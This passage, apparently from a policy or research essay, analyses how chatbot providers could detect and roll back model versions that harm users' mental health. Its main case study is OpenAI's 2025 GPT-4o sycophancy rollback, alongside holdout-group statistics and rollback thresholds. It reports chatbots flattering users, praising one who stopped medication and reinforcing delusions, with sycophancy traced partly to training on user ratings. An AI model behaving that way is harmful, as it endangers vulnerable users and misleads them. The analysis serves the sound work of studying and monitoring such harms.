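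The article aims to replace anecdotes with "denominators and effect sizes". Clinicians can count patients, but the denominators have to come from the provider, which knows how many people used each model version and for how long. A donated transcript with dates would show which version a patient had used, and the provider's records would show how many others had used it without appearing in the reports. The proposal needs both the transcripts and the records, and it would still miss people who never seek treatment.

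### Privacy

Most of these indicators require a person or a program to examine conversations that people have at their worst moments, and to store a conclusion about their mental health. A provider can limit this intrusion in several ways, but each removes some information.

Aggregate analysis hides individual users. Clio, Anthropic's tool for aggregate analysis, groups summaries of similar conversations, much as the system used by Sharma and colleagues did, and withholds any group that is too small. This works well for studying what people use a chatbot for. But an analysis that treats conversations separately cannot connect one user's sessions on different days, and a new kind of delusion may begin among too few users to form a visible group.

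A provider could keep that connection by computing a yes-or-no flag for each account internally, deleting the flags after a few months and publishing only totals. Measuring incidence as defined above requires only about two months of flags. But outsiders would have to trust the totals, and the system would still assess the health of people who never agreed to it.

Consent panels address that objection by asking people first. They can also combine transcripts with surveys, which aggregate analysis cannot do. But many people drop out along the way. The conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied came from a survey of 303 users of Replika and Character.AI:

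| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 303 |
| Agreed to donate conversations | 167 |
| Sent more than screenshots | 130 |
| Sent histories with usable dates | 63 |

Only about one person in five supplied a record that could show change over time. The researchers protected their privacy by running open models on their own machines and paraphrasing quotations. People who refuse to share their chats may also differ from people who agree in the very trait being studied, since someone who believes a technology company is watching them is unlikely to send that company their chat history.

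The two methods can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. If panel members also spoke to a clinician, the provider could estimate its classifier's sensitivity and specificity and use them to correct its anonymous totals for everyone else. The correction would fail if the classifier's error rates were different for people who had declined to join the panel.

### Heavy use that does no harm

Measuring hours or night-time use will also count novelists, students before exams and people on night shifts, which treats an ordinary choice as a symptom. Some classifiers that don't measure hours are also biased against heavy users. At the message-level specificity of 99.96% worked out above, a healthy user who sends 1,000 messages a week would have about a 32% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 1% for someone who sends 26.

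How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reports that, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI moved to strengthen its system for reporting users to the police. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, warned that more people would be wrongly flagged. He pointed to automated searches for child abuse images, which had flagged parents who photographed their children in the bath. With a precision of 5%, 19 out of 20 reports to the police would be wrong. The same flags can still give an accurate total without anyone having to identify the users.

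Milder responses also have drawbacks. A chatbot that becomes wary whenever a user seems unusual may abandon harmless role-play or lecture someone who holds an unorthodox theory. The JMIR article warns that excessive interruptions could drive users away and argues that abruptly ending a difficult conversation may itself do harm.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding proportionately, and only to patterns that recur and reinforce one another. Their definition of overreliance does not depend on the amount of use, so a doubling of a user's hours would only be a reason to look at other indicators. It would be a reason for concern if the user were also losing sleep and repeatedly saying that nobody else understands.

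A provider judging a new model version can avoid much of the problem by randomly assigning users to the old version or the new one. Each group will then contain about the same share of novelists and night workers, who will raise both groups' counts about equally and so won't affect the difference between them. But if the new version is better at helping with novels, novelists will spend more hours on it without being harmed. To distinguish that from dependence, the provider would have to ask users in both groups how they are sleeping and how often they see their friends.

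## How long detection takes: ChatGPT in 2025

Random assignment can show a provider which of two versions is worse, but not how soon the provider will notice a problem or what it will do about it. OpenAI's record in 2025 gives some idea of both. Two versions of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, were too sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the newer one within days and restored the older one.

### The parts of detection lag

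The detection lag, from users' first exposure to the provider's decision, has three parts:

detection lag = exposure to harm + harm to first signal + signal to decision

Exposure to harm is the time the harm takes to develop. Harm to first signal ends when some sign of the harm reaches the provider, through a classifier, a complaint or a news story. Signal to decision is the time the provider spends working out what the sign means and what to do. Users then stay exposed a little longer while engineers remove the version:

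total exposure = detection lag + removal time

The office worker's suspicions took two months to develop. Suppose her sister wrote to the provider a month later, and the provider spent two weeks deciding to withdraw the version. The detection lag would be about 104 days, and a one-day rollback would add only 1% to it.

A version with hundreds of millions of users will produce its first cases sooner than that, because some people use a chatbot for many hours a day. A provider that recognised those early cases could act long before the typical case develops. But a few cases without a comparison group do not show that the version caused them, so the provider may need longer to decide.

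### The April version

OpenAI published a postmortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that dates each step:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, 24 April | Began to roll out the update |
| Friday, 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday, 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday, 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

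A system prompt is a set of instructions the model receives with every conversation, so a provider can change it without retraining the model. Detection took about three days, and users were exposed for about five days in total.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the same events from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that users complained right away. One mockingly proposed a café that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". More alarmingly, ChatGPT praised a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, according to *AI Psychosis* (2026), an Observer investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center.

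Anyone could see the flattery in a single reply, so OpenAI did not have to wait for the update to harm someone before learning of the fault. People who disliked the flattery complained in public.

### Why the tests passed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use prepared prompts instead of live traffic. These covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, among other things, and the results looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring but had not made that research part of the release process, and no release test measured sycophancy. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out.

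OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test. They seemed to like the new version, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of responses and how much they used ChatGPT. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back every day. OpenAI counted this in the update's favour, although more frequent use can also be a sign of dependence.

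Thumbs-up data also helped cause the problem. During reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

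OpenAI therefore used the same kind of rating to train the model and to judge it. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them, so the A/B result was weaker evidence than it appeared. Sharma and colleagues found a similar bias in ratings by Claude's users.

OpenAI said in its first statement about the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily instead. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but someone whose delusion makes them feel important may remain satisfied for months.

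The only warning before the launch came from people who had talked to the model at length. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. Three employees told them that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. Both accounts say that good A/B results led OpenAI to launch the update despite the testers' doubts.

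After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. Its release of a new GPT-5.6 Sol version in August 2026, despite the lower self-harm score, is hard to reconcile with that commitment. But the live experiments it relied on were better evidence than the April 2025 A/B test, because they measured the chatbot's responses and not only whether users liked them.

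### The version that the rollback restored

The rollback restored a version released in late March, which OpenAI described as more balanced. It was more balanced than the April update, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them. They say OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

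Warnings had begun in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, confirmed that the emails had alerted OpenAI to a new kind of behaviour. The people writing were delighted with ChatGPT, so a provider that counted only complaints would have missed their emails.

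Signals also appeared outside the company. In March, a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that her son had suffered a "delusional breakdown", according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025) records that by May, Reddit users and a Rolling Stone article had described people who believed that ChatGPT was divine or had awakened them as prophets.

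The company's response took much longer than it had in April:

| Month in 2025 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March | Leaders receive the emails, and OpenAI releases the March version late in the month | Reporting, with Kwon's confirmation of the emails |
| April | OpenAI replaces the March version, then restores it | OpenAI's statements and reporting |
| June | OpenAI's head of safety systems tells staff about work to protect vulnerable users | Reporting |
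| August | GPT-5, which is less validating, becomes the default | OpenAI's statements and reporting |
| October | OpenAI updates GPT-5 again and publishes its estimates of users who show signs of psychosis, mania or attachment | OpenAI's statements |

ChatGPT got a less validating default more than four months after OpenAI released the March version. OpenAI may have adjusted GPT-4o in the meantime, since it said after the rollback that it was testing further fixes.

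This lag is harder to divide into parts than the April update's. The emails arrived in March and the version came out late that month, so some of the emails, perhaps all, must have been about an earlier version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the change in ChatGPT's behaviour to a series of updates. If they are right, users' exposure began before late March and the true lag was longer.

The date of the decision is uncertain too. OpenAI was working on protections by June, so it had decided to do something by then, but neither account describes a decision to withdraw the March version because it was harming people. OpenAI replaced that version with a new model built partly for other reasons.

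| | April version | Late-March version |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to harm | No harm needed, because the tone was visible in single replies | From hours to months in reported cases |
| First signal | Testers' doubts before launch, then immediate public complaints | Emails in March, possibly about an earlier version |
| Decision | By the third day after the rollout began | Work on protections under way by June |
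| Removal | About 24 hours | New default model in August |

Removal time depended on whether OpenAI had a usable replacement ready, and had little to do with how fast engineers worked. In April, they had a previous version ready. Once that version was itself the problem, OpenAI had to build a safer one, so removal took as long as development.

A long lag does disproportionate damage when a harm develops slowly. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users that spring. Suppose that a version causes one additional serious case per million users in each week, either from the start or only after eight weeks of exposure:

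| Time until removal | Cases if harm starts at once | Cases if harm needs eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | about 360 | 0 |
| 18 weeks | 9,000 | 5,000 |

The rate is invented, but the zero is why a quick rollback is so valuable. However, a rollback protects users only if the restored version is safe. Someone who used ChatGPT throughout the spring of 2025 went from one sycophantic version to another and back, so their five days on the April version were only part of their exposure to sycophancy.

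### What OpenAI was looking for

OpenAI could have found signs of harm sooner if it had searched for them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. It already had the classifiers for emotional use that Adler later ran on Brooks's transcript.

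OpenAI also had the results of its study with MIT, which came out in the same month as the emails and found that the heaviest users fared worst. The safety researchers' idea for acting on this was to suggest a break to people in very long sessions. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed, and the company did not adopt the idea until months later.

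The colleagues were right that the study could not show that long use caused the harm. But less proof is enough to justify a reminder to take a break, because an unnecessary reminder would annoy some users, whereas months without one could hurt users if the researchers were right.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. On 26 August, the company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which mentioned that ChatGPT was suggesting breaks during very long sessions. OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but give an answer that broke its rules many messages later.

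GPT-5 had been the default for some weeks by then, and OpenAI said that it gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. In the same post, OpenAI said that if a user claimed they could drive around the clock because two nights without sleep had made them invincible, ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce the belief. OpenAI was still working on an update that would have ChatGPT explain the danger and recommend rest. The post describes human review only for users who seemed to be planning to harm others, which would not have covered the office worker or Brooks.

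In October, a team of psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long conversations meaningfully more reliable. In its August post, OpenAI had also mentioned research on carrying safeguards from one conversation to the next. In May 2026, it described its safety summaries, which do this for some risks.

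The October estimates don't measure the effect of the March version, because OpenAI's safety team based them on conversations sampled after the release of GPT-5. The team estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without a comparable estimate from the spring, we can't tell whether that is a large improvement on GPT-4o or no improvement at all.

### How much the updates caused

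Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Like the reports to the Human Line Project, these cases cannot show how common such crises were, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway. Altman said that a very small percentage of users in fragile mental states could have serious problems. Mental health professionals told the journalists that this might understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

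Plaintiffs make stronger claims about cause. Fortune (2025) reported seven suits in November 2025 alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions, including people with no earlier mental health problems. These are allegations, and in the Raine case OpenAI argues that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. Raine's death is also hard to blame on one version, because most of his use came before the March version.

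According to the Pulitzer Center, Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, and other experts regard the period when GPT-4o was most sycophantic as the clearest evidence yet that technology companies can shape users' beliefs. The Center also reports that the most extreme effects appeared to ease after OpenAI changed the model. This would be expected if sycophancy had contributed to them, but it is an impression rather than a count of new cases.

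The account also puts the period at two weeks, but by OpenAI's dates the April update was in use for about five days. The March version was available for much longer, so it more plausibly contributed to crises that continued through the summer, though other things could have too.

### Other chatbots

The Observer's investigation also shows how long detection can take when nobody around the user connects the illness with a chatbot. Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker in the west of England, began using xAI's chatbot Grok to look for ways to earn money from home. Within days he was talking to it for hours at a time, and he later stopped sleeping. His family took him to several hospitals, but each sent him home. His family also encouraged him to use his laptop, because nothing else kept him still.

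In April 2025 Jim entered a psychiatric facility under the Mental Health Act. Staff let him keep his devices, and he continued messaging Grok. He had a history of trauma and addiction, but not of psychosis or mania. His doctors now attribute the psychotic episode to his chatbot use, but it took months for anyone to make the connection. Jim learned of similar cases by chance, from a news article about the Human Line Project. xAI did not reply to The Observer's request for comment.

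In this case, the harm took much longer to detect than heavy use took to begin. A faster complaints process at xAI would not have helped, because the people who might have complained did not know the cause. Hours of use would have been a quicker signal.

Legal claims against two other companies, Character.AI and Google, describe alleged harms but do not establish when either company first had a warning or what it did next. According to Fortune (2025), the parents of a 14-year-old boy allege that a Character.AI chatbot encouraged him to take his own life after months of inappropriate messages. In February 2026, the father of a Florida man sued Google, alleging that its chatbot Gemini had drawn his son into a delusional world and coached him through suicide. Character.AI has settled several families' lawsuits, and Google says it develops its safeguards with mental health professionals.

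In April 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic, after weeks of complaints, had blamed engineering mistakes for a month-long decline in the quality of Claude Code, its programming tool. The decline was not a harm to anyone's mental health, but it lasted a month even though programmers could notice it in their daily work. OpenAI's three days in April 2025 may therefore have been unusually quick, even for a visible fault.

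### When the company has the signal

A provider can also detect a danger and still not act in time. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review flagged a ChatGPT user who described gun violence scenarios. Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026) reports that staff debated whether to tell the police, but company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's standard of a "credible and imminent" risk. OpenAI banned the account. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

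The person kept using ChatGPT after the ban. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it found a second account only after the shooting, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026). An indicator that tracks accounts would have counted this person as two users, one who left and one who joined. It is disputed who made the decision in June. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes lawsuits claiming that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this.

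A California woman makes a similar allegation about a case closer to the office worker's. According to OECD's *OpenAI Sued for ChatGPT's Role in Stalking and Harassment* (2026), her lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her former partner's delusions and helped him harass her for months, and that OpenAI did not restrict his access despite repeated warnings. If so, most of the delay came after the first signal, and better classifiers would not have shortened it.

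Reporting a user to the police can seriously harm someone who is only writing fiction, while withdrawing a model version doesn't accuse anyone. Yet in June 2025 OpenAI had a standard for reporting users to the police, regardless of how it applied that standard, and had shown two months earlier that it had no standard for withdrawing a model.

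## Setting a rollback threshold for a slow and rare harm

To set a standard for withdrawing a model, a provider has to decide what to count, what level is normal, how large a rise to accept, how long to watch, whom to compare and what to do. The table is a first draft of such a rule for signs of psychosis or mania. Its baseline is OpenAI's estimate from October 2025. The other values, and the scenarios in the calculations that follow, are illustrative.

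| Part of the rule | First draft |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of weekly users who show signs of psychosis or mania |
| Baseline | 0.07% |
| Ceiling | 0.077%, a tenth above the baseline |
| Observation window | Four weeks |
| Comparison group | Users whom the provider randomly keeps on the previous version |
| Action | Restore the previous version for everyone |

The wording of the indicator matters because people will argue about it once it could force the rollback of a popular version. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) suggests phrasing it as a question with a fixed population, outcome and period. Its example counts the conversations per calendar year in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and AI systems encourage such thoughts or fail to discourage them. A rollback rule would count people instead of conversations and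 name the model version.

A chatbot provider should count only cases above the baseline against its error budget, because most of the 0.07% may have nothing to do with the chatbot. Background errors in software are different, because the service itself produces them. Google Cloud, for example, describes a hypothetical service whose ordinary background errors use half of its 0.1% error budget.

A single ceiling also treats all cases alike. *Evaluation Blindness* weights a critical failure three times as heavily as a medium one, and a provider could give a hospital admission more weight than a week of grandiose messages. But a drop in mild cases should not offset a suicide under any weighting, so the gravest outcomes need a separate limit.

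### How many users the comparison takes

Suppose the new version raises weekly prevalence by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084%. Two random groups of users will differ slightly by chance even if the versions are equally safe. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance difference. With n users in each group and prevalences p₁ and p₂:

standard error² = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n

A two-sided 5% test calls a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so it gives a false alarm one time in 20 when the versions are the same. The measured difference varies around the true one. For it to pass that mark 80% of the time (80% power), the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives:

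n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × 0.001539 / 0.00014² ≈ 616,000 users per group

This assumes perfect labels. The classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 1.0553% of one group and 1.0664% of the other. Putting those shares into the same formula gives:

n = 7.84 × 0.02099 / 0.0001106² ≈ 13.5 million users per group

The requirement grows 22-fold, mainly because the classifier wrongly flags about 1% of all users, and the random variation in those false alarms drowns out the few extra cases. The size of the rise matters even more:

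| Prevalence with the new version | Users per group, perfect labels | Users per group, imperfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14% (double) | 34,000 | 550,000 |
| 0.084% (a fifth higher) | 616,000 | 13.5 million |
| 0.077% (a tenth higher) | 2.4 million | 54 million |

A company with a million weekly users has too few to fill the two groups of 616,000 needed even with perfect labels. With the imperfect classifier, it would have slightly less than an 80% chance of noticing that cases had doubled. A company with 800 million users could fill two groups of 13.5 million with 3.4% of them. But with groups of that size, the company would detect a version exactly at the draft ceiling of 0.077% only about 29% of the time, so it would need larger groups or a higher ceiling. Watching the same people for four weeks provides less information than watching four times as many people for one week, because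 many of the same cases and false alarms recur each week.

Avoiding false alarms matters more than finding every case when comparing versions, so a provider can reduce the number of users it needs by choosing a stricter classifier. With 40% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity, the classifier would miss most cases, but the provider would need only about 2 million users per group to detect the one-fifth increase.

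Large groups reduce only random error. If the new version changes the classifier's error rates, the comparison will show a false difference even with 13.5 million users, so clinicians would have to check samples from both groups without knowing which version each person had used.

Small providers have fewer options. Google has a similar problem with services that get very little traffic, where one failed request in an hour can set off an alarm. It suggests monitoring related services together, generating artificial traffic or using a longer window. Several small chatbot companies could pool their counts if they used the same model, though a fault in one company's product might then be hidden in the average. Artificial users could help test the chatbot's responses, but they can't be used to measure how often people become ill.

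### The budget in user-weeks

The number of people affected also depends on how long a version stays in use. A user-week here is one person showing signs in one week. With 800 million weekly users, the draft rule allows this excess over four weeks:

800 million × (0.077% − 0.07%) × 4 = 224,000 user-weeks

If the new version doubles prevalence as soon as everyone has it, the excess is 800 million × 0.07%, or 560,000 user-weeks per week. This uses up the budget in 0.4 weeks, or under three days.

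| Prevalence with the new version | Burn rate | Time until the budget is gone | Excess after a four-week lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.077% | 1 | 4 weeks | 224,000 user-weeks |
| 0.084% | 2 | 2 weeks | 448,000 user-weeks |
| 0.14% | 10 | 2.8 days | 2.24 million user-weeks |

A provider that takes four weeks to act on a doubling therefore exceeds its harm budget tenfold. Acting sooner is difficult because people take time to become ill or dependent. A company of this size gets enough users for the statistics in a single week, but observing a hundred million users for one week does not show what happens to any of them in the eighth.

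When a harm is slow, some of the damage comes after the rollback. Suppose the version doubles the number of new cases instead of doubling prevalence at once, and a case lasts ten weeks on average. After four weeks, the provider would have recorded only about 394,000 excess user-weeks. If it then restored a safe version, the people who had already developed signs would add another 1.85 million before they recovered. The total is the same 2.24 million, but more than four-fifths of it comes after the rollback, which is another reason to use incidence as the trigger.

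The draft should also add up the excess instead of requiring several bad weeks in a row. Google advises against alerts that fire only when errors stay above a limit for a set time, because one good reading resets the timer. In its example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten without ever triggering such an alert. A rule that required four consecutive weeks above 0.077% would have the same flaw.

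### Frequent updates

Users have to stay on one version long enough for a harm to develop, and they rarely do. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between May 2024 and early May 2025, about one every ten weeks. The late-March version had been out for about four weeks when the April update replaced it.

If a harm takes eight weeks to appear and each version is replaced after ten, the provider has two weeks to see what a version did before replacing it. During the first eight weeks of a new version, the people falling ill would be those whose exposure began under the old one. A provider that only compared the figures before and after the update would blame the new version for harm the old one caused, and might roll back to the old one.

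Long-term users make this even harder. Morrin and colleagues analysed reports in which the median length of use was 12 months, long enough to span five updates at that pace. They call for future surveillance to track how harms relate to model releases.

### Holdout groups

One solution is a holdout group, which consists of users whom the provider randomly keeps on an older version so that it can attribute later differences to the new one. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) describes long-running holdouts as a frequent practice in online experiments. According to *SQR* (2018), however, companies eventually end most of them without having learned anything, and should run one only if they have good reason to think that people will respond to a feature differently over time. That condition clearly applies to chatbot harms that build up over long use.

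A standard holdout keeps one group on an old version while everyone else receives every update. After a year, the difference between them shows the combined effect of five updates but not which ones caused harm. To judge each release separately, a provider could randomly select two groups at each launch and keep one on the old version and the other on the new one for 26 weeks. With a release every ten weeks, up to three pairs would run at once. At 13.5 million people per group, the six groups would include 81 million people, or about 10% of 800 million users. The provider should also keep counting people who stop using the chatbot. Otherwise, a version that drives healthy users away would seem to harm those who stay, because the remaining group would be sicker on average.

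*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, shows why the wait can be worthwhile. It describes an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality filters, such as those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

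Such reversals are rare, according to the workshop's participants. Netflix re-examined 200 of its tests and found that in 95% of them it would have made the same launch decision at two weeks as at two months. But these experiments measured things like activity and viewing, which a company can observe from the first day. Sigerson and colleagues note that early readings are a poorer guide when the outcome is an infrequent, one-time event, and a first psychotic episode is such an event. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) likewise warns that the results of short experiments can differ substantially from the effects of lasting product changes.

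Holdouts raise an ethical problem because the provider withholds a model it believes is better. If OpenAI had kept 13.5 million people on the August 2025 version of GPT-5 when it released the October one, about 9,500 of them would have shown signs of psychosis or mania in any given week. These people would have received undesired responses in difficult conversations nearly three times as often as people on the new version, based on OpenAI's estimate of the improvement, and few would have known they were in an experiment.

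The best defence of holdouts is that moving everyone to a new version at once is also an experiment, one that exposes more people to an unknown risk and gives up the means of measuring it. This defence holds only while the provider is unsure which version is safer, so the provider should decide in advance what evidence would end the holdout early. It should also give both groups emergency safeguards such as crisis hotlines. It could leave out children and anyone who has already shown signs of illness. This would protect some of the most vulnerable people and fit a study that counts only new cases, but the results would be a poor guide to the effect on those left out.

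### A fast measure and a slow one

Even a perfect holdout takes months to give an answer. A provider could reduce the damage in the meantime with a rule that has two levels:

| | Fast level | Slow level |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider measures | How often the chatbot keeps supporting a false belief after it has endorsed one | New cases per user assigned, confirmed by clinicians or surveys |
| When it has a result | Within days | After 12 to 26 weeks |
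| Trigger | A clear rise over the previous version | Excess cases above the budget |
| Action | Stop giving the version to more people | Restore the earlier version for everyone |

The fast measure is a proxy, an early sign that may not predict the harm itself. Acting on weak evidence is reasonable at this level because a pause causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. Software teams already use graduated responses like this. In Google Cloud's example, an automated alert goes first to the reliability engineers, who ask the developers for help if they need it. The engineers block releases only when the 30-day budget has run out and nobody has found the cause.

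A pause is useful only if the version has not yet reached everyone. Google gives the example of a service whose monthly error budget would last 26 seconds in a total outage. If engineers release a faulty change to only 1% of users first, the budget lasts 43 minutes. If a new chatbot version doubled the prevalence of a harm, releasing it to 5% of 800 million users would make the budget of 224,000 user-weeks last eight weeks instead of under three days. Those 40 million people would also be more than enough for a comparison.

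The rule can be tested on that same doubling, assuming that the slow measure takes 12 weeks to confirm it:

| What the provider does | Excess before the rollback | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Releases to everyone at once | 6.72 million user-weeks | 30 |
| Releases to 5%, and the proxy triggers a pause there | 336,000 user-weeks | 1.5 |
| Releases to 5% for two weeks, sees nothing in the proxy, then releases to everyone | 5.66 million user-weeks | 25 |

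Nearly all of the benefit depends on the proxy, because the careful start does little to reduce the excess if the proxy fails. When the proxy works, the rule cuts the excess by 95%, though the provider still goes over budget.

The rule could have stopped the April 2025 update to GPT-4o during its A/B test, because that version was flattering enough for a simple sycophancy test to detect. The sycophantic late-March version would have been harder to catch. An earlier update may already have made ChatGPT too agreeable, so the new version could have looked normal by comparison. The rule would help the office worker least, because if every response she received was unobjectionable, the proxy would stay flat and only the slow measure could reveal the harm. The provider could guard against such cases by keeping every new version at 5% until the slow measure's results were in, but that would take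 12 weeks, which is longer than the average interval between OpenAI's updates.

*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) simulated an automatic monitor that switches to a fallback system when failures increase. In each of 2,000 sequences of 2,000 tasks, the failure rate began at 2% and jumped halfway through. When the rate jumped to 20%, the monitor raised an alarm every time, after 55 tasks on average. When it jumped to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm in only 45% of the sequences, after 490 tasks on average. A chatbot provider sees far more traffic than this, but its monitor would still take much longer to detect a small increase than a large one.

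In the simulation, once the failure rate had jumped to 20%, switching to a fallback that failed 1% of the time was worthwhile only if the fallback's other drawbacks were, per task, less than 0.19 times as bad as a failure. That figure is the difference between the two failure rates. OpenAI faced a similar choice in April 2025, when it decided against restoring an even older version of GPT-4o. If a provider hasn't decided beforehand how much usefulness it would give up to avoid a case of psychosis, it will have to decide during the incident, when the drawbacks of withdrawal are most obvious.

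In the same paper, an audit of 400 tasks approved a system 85% of the time even though one subgroup, making up 1% of the tasks, failed at three times the permitted rate. With 1,600 tasks, the audit approved the system almost every time, because the larger sample gave a more precise estimate of the average, which was acceptable. A rollback rule therefore needs separate ceilings for groups at particular risk, such as people who use the chatbot for many hours a day.

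### Checking that the fast measure works

To validate the proxy, a provider would need several past releases in which it had randomly assigned users to the old or new version and followed them for months. For each release, it would compare the early change in the proxy with the later change in new cases of harm. It would then use some of the releases to choose the trigger level and the others to test it. The most important result would be how often the proxy had failed to reach that level before a real increase in harm.

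Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that companies should use experiments, not correlations among users, to learn how an early measure relates to a long-term effect. Correlations mislead because people who differ on the early measure usually differ in other ways too. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, correlational methods sometimes got even the direction of the long-term effect wrong. For a chatbot, long sessions might predict later illness because people who are becoming ill stay up late.

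Few companies have run enough long experiments to show that a proxy is reliable. Even if the proxy correctly predicts the direction of the outcome in every release, the provider needs 29 releases to be 95% confident that it is right at least 90% of the time, because 0.9ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at n = 29. At five releases a year, that takes nearly six years, and the models will have changed a great deal by then. Researchers could gather the evidence faster by testing deliberately warmer or more sycophantic versions on volunteers, as Kirk and colleagues did, although the volunteers would have to accept the risk.

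Replaying old conversations with a new model before release offers a more promising proxy than engagement, which also rises as people grow dependent. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) checks the company's use of this method against what happened after launch. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered its forecasts for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in advance. Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about ten. The method was better than OpenAI's usual difficult test prompts at predicting which behaviours would become much more or less common.

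A forecast with a typical error of 50% is far too imprecise to enforce a ceiling of 10%, but it could justify a pause if it showed a behaviour tripling. OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In early experiments, simulating several responses per conversation instead of one did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But those experiments forecast how often the model misbehaves, so this finding is weak evidence about harms that build up over many exchanges.

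### A vaccine withdrawn in 1999

Drug regulators have dealt with slow and rare harms for decades. Trials before approval are too small and too short to reveal every side effect, so companies and regulators keep monitoring a drug once the public is using it. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, a proposal for monitoring AI systems, Williams and Scurrell (2026) call this monitoring the closest analogue to tracking harms such as dependence on a chatbot. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) also calls for surveillance of chatbots after release, including those not intended for medical use.

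The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield shows how the two levels can be used together. The United States licensed it in August 1998 to protect infants against a common cause of severe diarrhoea. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with one of about 4,600 who received a placebo. There were too few cases to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

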